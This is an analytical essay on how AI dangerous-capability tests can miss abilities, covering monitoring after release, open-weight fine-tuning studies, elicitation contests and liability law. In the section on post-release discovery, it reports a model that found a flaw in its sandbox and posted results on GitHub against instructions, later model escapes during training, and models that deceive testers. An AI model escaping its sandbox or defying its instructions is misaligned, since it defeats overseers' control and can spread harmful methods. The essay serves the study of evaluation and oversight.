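In the 2011 European bank stress test, 82 of the 90 banks with published results passed. The European Court of Auditors names five of those 82 that governments had to rescue or recapitalise by the end of 2013: Dexia, Bankia, the Dutch bank SNS and two Slovenian banks. That is about 6% of the banks that passed, but the auditors were giving examples, so there may have been more.

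A 6% error rate is weak evidence of the test's sensitivity, because most of the banks may have been sound. If a weak bank is defined as one that needed a rescue by the end of 2013, the test caught at most eight weak banks, since only eight failed it, and missed at least five. Its sensitivity was therefore at most 8/13, or 62%, and any further misses would lower that figure.

The EBA objected that the auditors' examples came more than a year after the test and beyond the period it covered. The objection is fair for SNS and the Slovenian banks, but Dexia and Bankia needed help within a year. Counting only those two as misses raises the ceiling to 80%.

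Weak tests can also go unnoticed when no crisis exposes them. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test left out some risky banks. Its simulated shocks were also milder than the 2008 crisis, according to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble*. No banking collapse on that scale followed, so the 2018 test rarely appears in lists of failed tests, even though it repeated some of the old mistakes.

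The known cases of missed AI abilities have the same bias. They come from models that somebody tested again, usually because there was reason to expect a better result. Models that nobody retested might have large elicitation gaps or none at all.

### What carries over to AI

OFHEO's unchanged model closely resembles AISI's old token limit for hacking tasks, which kept results comparable over time but hid more of what AI models could do with each new release. Testers can keep the old settings for comparison, but they also need to run the test with current settings before using it to judge whether a model is safe.

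AI testing also relies on an assumption of "no new business." OFHEO tested the loans on the companies' books and missed the ones they were about to add. AI testers examine one checkpoint in one scaffold, and the developer or its customers may later add training, tools or a larger inference budget. Forecasting those additions is speculative, as the audit office said about future loans, but leaving them out amounts to assuming there won't be any.

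AI developers mostly test their own models, much as European banks calculated their own results. Outside testers help only if they have enough staff, time and access to check the company's work, and the EBA had too little of all three. The American test of 2009 also suggests that a developer should have stronger safeguards ready before it starts testing. After a bad result, the developer can then still release the model with some inconvenience or lost revenue, so its staff have less reason to hope the test finds nothing.

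Other features don't carry over to AI as well. Boeing overestimated pilots by expecting them to respond well to a problem they had not been told about, so aircraft testers should plan for pilots who are slow and confused. AI testers who under-elicit a model make the opposite mistake. They underestimate what users and attackers can do with it, and should plan for attackers who are patient and skilled.

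OFHEO also had better evidence than AI testers have. Borrowers default every month, so it could have compared its forecasts with real defaults and noticed the growing error. AI testers have no similar record of people using AI to cause catastrophes and can't wait for one, so they have to check their methods on substitutes, such as models with planted abilities.

The largest difference is that attackers, unlike house prices in a stress test, look for ways around an AI company's protections, and they can use better scaffolds and methods invented after the test. PIP is the closest case because it actively deceived its certifier. Regulators could still stop PIP's sales and ground Boeing's planes once they knew about the danger, but nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights.

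## Can discovery after release make up for what tests missed?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still correct a mistaken null result after release by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. OpenAI relies on this in what it calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually more capable models and learning from how people use each one.

In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because no company can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Millions of users will try things that a small team of testers never considered. Gradual release is also supposed to keep each surprise small. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it initially held back GPT-2 because it expected AI to become powerful in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of smaller steps and concludes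 that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI's post moved it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, even a weak test that found no danger would be enough to justify release. But OpenAI has since held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on less than incontrovertible evidence. The company's head of safety systems said at the time that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

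Under-elicitation causes a different problem for the argument, because even a model that improves only slightly on the last one can produce a large surprise. An ability that testers miss may stay hidden for months, then become available to every user at once when somebody publishes a better scaffold. GPT-4's tenfold improvement on SWE-bench Lite came from a new scaffold around the same model.

### What has to go right after release

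*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a good example of this approach working. OpenAI staff had limited, monitored access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and posted the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

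This worked because people were watching, could act on what they saw, and could cut off access before much harm was done. Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already copied the method, and several later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. This method only improved the training of a small language model, but a method for making a virus more dangerous could spread just as easily.

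OpenAI published this account on the same day that it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during evaluations that it ran without its usual monitors. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which flagged a later escape within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But that escape happened in OpenAI's own training run, where no customer was trying to hide anything.

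### How much harm happens before discovery

The number of harmful uses before discovery is roughly the rate of misuse multiplied by the detection lag, the time until the developer finds out. Suppose a missed ability leads to three successful attacks a week. There would be six attacks with a lag of two weeks and 78 with a lag of six months. If attackers share the method and the rate doubles every month, there would be about 7 attacks in two weeks and about 1,180 in six months.

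The lag depends on what share of attacks the developer notices. If its monitoring catches each attack with probability *d*, independently of the others, the first attack it notices will on average be number 1/*d*. At a steady three attacks a week, the average lag would be two weeks if the developer noticed about one attack in six, and six months if it noticed one in 78.

The average number of attacks before the first detection is 1/*d* however quickly they happen, so releasing a model to fewer people slows discovery as much as it slows attacks. A gradual release still helps, because fewer attacks happen while the developer investigates and responds, and because the developer can choose who gets access first. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Trusted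 testers are less likely to misuse a model and more likely to report what they find, though they may not try everything an attacker would.

Discovery after release can partly make up for a poor test. In the earlier example, a developer trusted a test that caught only 40% of dangerous models and lost 1.2 per model tested. If discovery after release prevented a fifth of the harm from the dangerous models that passed, the developer would break even. If it prevented half, the developer would gain 1.8 per model tested. These figures leave out the cost of monitoring and withdrawing models.

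This assumes that harm builds up gradually, but a catastrophe could happen all at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that someone uses the missed ability to cause one. The chance is about 2% over two weeks and 23% over six months, and the catastrophe could be the first sign that the model had the ability. OpenAI seems to accept that such risks should not be left to discovery after release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for risks that OpenAI should prepare for in advance, which are the risks that dangerous capability evaluations are meant to address.

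### Weights that nobody can recall

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the model weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI seeing their activity.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model or control who has access to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a reason for delaying gpt-oss that weights "can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

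Open weights make some discoveries easier, because outside researchers can fine-tune the model and study it closely. Their findings can help defenders prepare and make the developer more careful next time. But even if researchers found a dangerous ability on the day of release, attackers could keep using their copies of the model until society had better defences.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore tried to find out what attackers might later get it to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove nearly all the model's refusals. They also trained one version to do biology with a web browser and another to hack, giving the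 second 264 practice challenges.

They compared the results mainly with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold:

| Test | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
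| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | Zero without hints, as for every model tested |

The hacking version failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be practical mainly against targets that can't raise an alarm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model had not reached High in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

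This was much stronger elicitation than testing the model as released, which would have scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refused to answer. But the conclusion relies heavily on the comparison with o3, and OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High was itself a null result. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could have underestimated gpt-oss too. The simulated networks added little to the comparison, since every model scored zero on them without hints.

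Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better with more training data or a more elaborate scaffold. An attacker could also put back the biology data that OpenAI filtered out before training gpt-oss. That might not help much, because OpenAI trained o4-mini without the same filter and it did about as well on the biology tests.

METR (2025), an outside reviewer, examined OpenAI's methodology and results and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR could therefore recommend quick fixes, but a recommendation to extend the study by six months would have been out of scope.

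Wallace and colleagues also argue that gpt-oss added little risk because another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Their argument is stronger because they had not fine-tuned the other models, which might have been more capable than their scores suggested. But every company can use the same argument for its next release. Wallace and colleagues warn that small improvements could eventually take open models to High or Critical without any one release seeming to matter much.

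### Testing again as methods improve

The gpt-oss study estimated what an attacker could do in August 2025, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. For models that stay on the developer's servers, Redwood Research proposes repeating evaluations, treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. Each time, the developer would test under conditions at least as favourable to attackers as the current ones, including the best scaffolds available.

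This makes the testers' job easier. They can use whatever the research community publishes, so they only have to stay ahead of attackers who read the same research. They don't have to predict every future improvement or outperform the whole community. Staying ahead is more plausible against lone-wolf terrorists, Redwood Research's example, than against a government that develops better methods and keeps them secret.

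The time between tests also delays detection. If someone publishes a much better scaffold the day after a test and the next test is six months later, attackers could have the scaffold for those six months before the model is tested with it. Testing every two weeks would be expensive, particularly for a company still selling several older models. A cheaper option is to test again whenever a new scaffold greatly improves results on ordinary tasks, since it might also improve results on dangerous ones.

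### Learning from old conversations

Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI introduced in 2026, tests a new model before release using real conversations with an older, already released model. Researchers remove the older model's last reply, have the new model write one instead, and count how often the new model misbehaves, for example by lying about the tools it used. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

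For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and later compared them with real use. Across the models they studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

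The method also reduces evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. Outside auditors could run a less accurate version with public data. With 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

These results are about common misbehaviour, and the method would be poor at finding a rare dangerous ability. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends continuing with red-teaming and targeted tests. The conversations also come from people using an older model. If that model was bad at building exploits, skilled attackers may have stopped asking it for them, so few requests would reveal the new model's ability. OpenAI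 used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and a careful attacker would presumably refuse.

### Contests and bounties

Developers can also pay outsiders to look for abilities that their own testers missed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests in which Palisade Research invited teams to enter AI agents. The first had 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade had chosen challenges that it expected one of its own agents to solve about half the time. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven agents entered solved 19. The developers of one of those four spent about 500 hours on it, while another participant spent only 17 hours.

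The second contest, with 62 challenges, shows more clearly what one team can miss. Palisade's best agent solved only five, largely because its software could not interact with other machines. About two-thirds of the challenges required this. The only outside AI team solved 20. Without that team, the contest would have suggested that AI agents could solve only a quarter as many challenges. Some of the difference may have come from the choice of model rather than the scaffold.

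Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, which would pay people for getting the best performance out of a model. AI companies have offered bounties for finding ways around safeguards, but those provide little evidence of what a model can do once the safeguards fail. A prize may not attract many people, however. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to the first contest and none accepted, though another entered uninvited. Open contests are also unsuitable for some risks, since a public competition to design a more dangerous virus would itself be a hazard.

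A bounty gives honest researchers a reason to report what they find. An attacker with a valuable method may make more money by using it than by reporting it, and a report could lead the developer to block the method. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents don't solve this problem, because a developer can report only the incidents it knows about.

### Why drug monitoring is an easier case

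Drug regulators also rely on discovery after release. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators collect reports of suspected side effects once a drug is on sale. Patients and doctors usually want the problem found, and a regulator can stop further sales.

Even with this help, discovery can take years. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for about five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Cyberattacks are common too, and a victim may have no way to tell that the attacker used AI, which the attacker wants to keep secret.

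If a developer hears of no misuse after release, that is another null result, like a test that finds no dangerous capability, and the developer needs to know how much misuse its monitoring would have caught. OpenAI says it became confident enough to publish the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 because it had not observed significant misuse of the smaller versions. GPT-2 was too weak for a mistake to matter much. With a more dangerous model, a developer that reasoned the same way could overlook misuse its monitoring had missed and publish weights that nobody can recall.

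## Do legally required evaluations protect developers from liability?

If tests miss a dangerous ability and someone uses it to hurt people, the victims may sue the developer. The developer will probably reply that it ran every test the law required. In most American and European courts, that would help its defense but wouldn't end the case. None of the main AI laws makes a developer immune from injury claims because its tests found nothing, although lawmakers in California and Illinois have considered bills that came close to doing so.

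### What compliance can do for a defendant

Obeying a safety law can affect a lawsuit in three ways. It can be evidence that the company took reasonable care, which the court weighs alongside other evidence. It can give the company a defence that defeats the claim, or a presumption in its favour that the victim has to overcome. Or a federal law can pre-empt the claim by overriding the state law under which the victim is suing, in which case the court dismisses the claim without deciding whether the company was careful.

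American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence in a developer's favor. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, courts should consider whether a product met the safety rules that applied to it, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". Safety rules usually set a minimum, and a company may know about dangers that the regulator doesn't.

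Some states have given companies more protection. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk that caused the harm. A victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. In 1995, Michigan gave drug companies a nearly complete defence for drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Michigan patients harmed by Vioxx were largely unable to sue its maker, and the state repealed the law in 2023.

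Two Supreme Court cases show when pre-emption applies. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter through a type of review that takes about 1,200 hours on average. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court held that the patient's claims would impose such requirements. He lost without any court ruling on whether the catheter was badly designed.

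In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not barred such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission.

For now, AI developers are closer to Wyeth's position. They can test more thoroughly than the law requires and add safeguards, and no federal law bars states from hearing injury claims about AI models. That could change. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Whether such a law protected developers from injury claims would depend largely on its provisions on state law.

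The quality of the required tests would matter too. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims about a pacemaker that had reached the market through a quicker FDA review. That review took about 20 hours on average and mainly checked whether a device resembled an older one. If Congress wanted federal AI evaluations to replace injury claims, the 1,200-hour review would be a better template.

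### What state laws ask for

Three states have passed similar laws that require AI developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, begin a year later.

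SB 315 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. Like the other two laws, it doesn't specify how hard testers must try to reach a threshold. A company could therefore comply while using a token limit far below what attackers can afford. New York may eventually be stricter, because the RAISE Act lets a new state office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

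None of the three laws gives a developer a defence against injury claims. Illinois states that the duties in SB 315 "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Victims can't sue under SB 315 itself, but they can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. A victim in New York might also cite the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", though the finding doesn't create a right to sue.

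SB 315 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that wrongly called its model safe after a test that failed to bring out the model's full capabilities could use this exception if it had reasonably trusted the test. The exception covers penalties for the statement and doesn't apply to claims for harm that the model caused.

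Those penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A successful claim by people injured in a catastrophe could cost a developer far more.

Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor will report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including by following its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning what its model can do, much as PIP's certifier checked the manufacturer's procedures without learning what its breast implants contained.

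Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less. OpenAI's promise about elicitation is more specific than Google's, so a breach would be easier to prove. Illinois could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard of elicitation for every developer.

Texas rewards testing more directly. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a defendant may not be found liable if it discovers its violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". But the defence doesn't require the tests to be good, and it applies only when the state's attorney general sues under the Act, which mostly prohibits developing or using AI with harmful intent. A developer whose victims sued for negligence couldn't use the defence.

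### Shields that lawmakers dropped

California came closer to protecting developers. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm.

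This means the audit counts only as evidence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the phrase is unclear. The phrase doesn't favour either side, so a victim could presumably use an audit that found serious problems. SB 813 doesn't require any company to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards isn't enough on its own to make a company liable.

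The audits may not reveal much about a model's abilities. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft also covered assessments against "an advanced safety standard", which might have included tests of the model itself.

A companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits starting in 2029 and requires auditors to describe the limits of their work. If an audit examines capability tests, the auditor could use that description to say which elicitation methods the developer left out. Mondaq also reports that Newsom has since asked experts to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI companies to check the companies' risk assessments. Verifiers with that access would be more likely to notice weak elicitation.

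An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers much more. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for critical harms if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have met the publication condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

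Under-eliciting a model in a test is usually careless rather than reckless. The bill would have let a developer test a model without fine-tuning it, publish the null result in its transparency report and owe nothing to people harmed by the ability it missed. It covered harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, so the protection would have applied to the most serious harms a missed ability could cause.

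OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic said a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, and it had not passed when BillTrack50 (2026) recorded its status that summer. SB 315 passed both houses a week after SB 3444 went back to committee. By then, the senator who had introduced SB 3444 was one of SB 315's chief co-sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

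### What Europe asks for

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for testing than the American laws do. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, companies should use state-of-the-art elicitation methods to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers. These methods include adjusting the inference budget, scaffold and tools, and fine-tuning the model. The elicitation should at least match what relevant attackers could achieve and how people are likely to use the model. A company whose token limit was far below what attackers could afford would have trouble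 showing that it had met this standard.

Following the Code helps a company satisfy the regulator, which can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Compliance doesn't give the company a defence if victims sue. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so victims have to rely on national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

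That directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. A court will presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered.

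A developer that under-elicited its model in breach of the AI Act might therefore start the case at a disadvantage. This depends on whether courts count the Act's testing duty as a product safety requirement, which they have not yet decided. The directive contains no matching presumption that a product is safe if its maker followed the rules.

Victims would face other difficulties. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. Someone hurt in a cyberattack would need evidence that the attacker had used the model. They would also have to show that the model's dangerous ability was a defect. That is not obvious, since a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can kill with it. The better argument would be that people are entitled to expect safeguards on a model with that ability. If the court agreed, the attacker's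 part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed the victim.

### An ability that nobody could have found

The directive keeps a defence under which a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the company itself knew or what its competitors usually did.

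This defence should fail if testers skipped a published method that would have revealed the ability, or if they used a small token budget to save money despite knowing that a larger one often reveals more. The directive's test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, with no mention of how much the search would have cost.

A scaffold invented after release is a harder case. Under the directive, knowledge counts both when the company put the product on the market and while the product remained under its control. A model on the developer's own servers stays under its control, so the developer probably can't rely only on what was known at release and would have to keep testing as methods improved. If the developer had published the weights, it could argue that its control had ended and that later discoveries didn't count. The defence may therefore protect developers more when they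 publish weights, even though they can't reverse that kind of release.

The defence is most likely to succeed if only the attacker knew how to bring out the ability. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice said knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. A method a government developed in secret would not meet that condition.

There is also a good argument that the defence should rarely be available for missed abilities. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The makers knew that bottles could have such cracks, so they couldn't use the defence, even if no test would have found the crack in that bottle. In 2001, an English court reached a similar conclusion about blood infected with hepatitis C, which patients had received when doctors knew about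 the risk but couldn't screen for the virus.

AI developers know that tests miss abilities, and several have said so in public. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim that a missed ability was unknowable just because no existing method would have revealed it. Developers could reply that bottles from one production line are alike, while each new model is a new design with abilities nobody has seen before. A court might accept this argument for an entirely new kind of ability, but it would be less convincing for hacking or biology, where developers already test because they expect the ability to appear.

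EU countries can also refuse to allow the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the earlier directive.

| Law | What it asks of elicitation | Effect on an injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | State-of-the-art testing; the Code asks testers to match relevant attackers | No defence; a breach may count against the developer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No testing rules | A defence if nobody could have discovered the defect |
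| California SB 53 | No specific standard | No defence |
| New York RAISE Act | No specific standard so far | No defence |
| Illinois SB 315 | No specific standard, but annual compliance audits from 2028 | Existing claims remain |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors, not for elicitation | An audit to an approved standard is relevant evidence |
| Texas AI law | No specific standard | No defence; finding a violation by testing helps only against the state |
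| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | A published protocol and report | Would have blocked claims without intent or recklessness |

### A reward for the cheapest test

A legal shield could make developers test more, since they would have to run a test to qualify, but it could also give them a reason to choose a bad test. The earlier worked example, with its 10% chance of danger, gain of 5 and loss of 100, shows how. Suppose the developer releases every model that passes, and can choose between a test that detects 40% of dangerous models and one that detects 90%.

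As before, 96 of every 100 models pass the weak test, including six dangerous ones. With the strong test, 91 pass, including one dangerous one. What each test is worth to the developer, per model tested and before the cost of testing, depends on how often victims can make it pay for the harm:

| Legal rule | Weak test | Strong test | Advantage of the strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer always pays | −1.2 | 3.55 | 4.75 |
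| Developer never pays after a pass | 4.8 | 4.55 | −0.25 |
| Victims win 20% of the time | 3.6 | 4.35 | 0.75 |
| Victims win 20% of the time, but never after a strong test | 3.6 | 4.55 | 0.95 |
| Victims win 60% of the time after a weak test, 20% after a strong one | 1.2 | 4.35 | 3.15 |

With an unconditional shield, the developer would prefer the weak test even if the strong one were free, because the strong test would block the sale of five more models in every 100. All five would be dangerous, but the victims would bear the loss. A real developer might still choose the strong test out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but the shield would give it a reason to choose the weak one.

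The numbers are invented, and a real catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay. If the company would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, liability gives it less reason to test well than the first row suggests.

### Records that developers would rather not have

Without a liability shield, a developer may worry that its test records will help the people who sue it. A victim's lawyers can usually demand relevant documents, and they might find a tester's note that the token limit was too low or a warning that managers ignored. OpenAI's timeline of what its staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack is the sort of record they would want. A company that had never tested for dangerous capabilities would have fewer such documents.

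If victims in the example win 20% of the time against a developer that releases its models untested, releasing without testing is worth 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 to the developer. The weak test is worth 4.8 − 6*t*, where *t* is the victims' chance of winning when they have the test records. If the records raise that chance above 30%, the developer does better by not testing. But the strong test would be worth 3.55 even if victims always won, because it leaves so few dangerous models to sue over. Fear of lawsuits should therefore discourage weak tests more than strong ones, unless the strong test is expensive.

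Nobody has documented an AI company skipping a dangerous capability evaluation to avoid knowledge that could increase its liability, though a company that did so would have little reason to write it down. The law limits what a developer can gain from ignorance. The test under the Product Liability Directive is what anyone could have discovered, and under American negligence law it is what a careful company should have known. SB 3444 would have given developers more to gain from ignorance, because a developer that never learned of a danger would be harder to call reckless.

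Developers also cannot safely rely on weak testing being standard in their industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could similarly decide that a developer should have used fine-tuning or larger token budgets in its evaluations, even if few others did.

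Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later expressed negligence as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. AISI's hacking runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so 1,000 of them would cost about $10,000. If the possible loss is $1 billion, skipping those runs is negligent if they would have had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it.

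Lawmakers can also make records less risky to create. Illinois requires developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, but not if the deception occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The state also exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted reports it holds from public records requests, though a victim's lawyers can still ask the company for them.

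### Protection with conditions

A law could protect a developer's test records on the condition that the developer acts on the results. US law already sets this condition for lenders. If a lender tests itself for discrimination, finds a probable violation and takes corrective action, the results are privileged, meaning they can't be used against it in a discrimination claim. An AI law could similarly protect the results of extra elicitation if the developer added safeguards or held back the model. The protection should not cover the fact of what the model can do, or victims might be unable to prove their case.

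Another option is to treat testing as evidence but tell courts to examine its quality. Under SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, the factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have included the quality and rigour of the developer's work to investigate and evaluate the risks. SB 813 mentions only whether an audit met an approved standard. A court would have had more reason under SB 1047 to ask whether the testers had used fine-tuning or a realistic token budget.

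Lawmakers could also offer a full defence to developers that meet an elicitation standard. The Code of Practice already contains much of the wording for one. To qualify, a developer might have to show that its testers matched the relevant attackers, and that the same procedure could find abilities planted in other models. It would lose the defence if it had left out a known method, failed to retest when better methods appeared, or hidden results. Texas's presumption for products has a similar exception for manufacturers that withhold information from the government.

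This would be much safer than SB 3444, but it may not change developers' behaviour much. In the example where victims win 20% of the time, a full defence after a strong test raises that test's advantage only from 0.75 to 0.95. A developer that tests well has few dangerous models left to be sued over, so it gains little from the defence. The people harmed by those few models would also get no compensation.

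Making it easier for victims to win against developers that test badly has a larger effect. If leaving out a known method raised the victims' chance of winning from 20% to 60%, the strong test's advantage would rise to 3.15. Courts could do this by presuming that the omitted method would have revealed the ability, and letting the developer try to prove otherwise. This presumption would often help victims, because they rarely have the access or money to rerun the tests.

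Either rule needs a workable definition of a known method. A fixed list would be easy to follow but would soon go out of date, as OFHEO's stress test did. A phrase such as "state of the art" would cover new methods as research advances, but developers would have to guess what a court will decide years later. A compromise would be to count any method that researchers had published at least 90 days before the test and shown to raise scores substantially on a similar task. Developers would then have time to adopt new methods, and a court could check the publication dates.

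## Should a limited budget buy deeper tests or more risk areas?

Drawing out a model's full abilities takes time and money, and outside testers are short of both. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* quotes Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, as saying in July 2026 that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes an earlier Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

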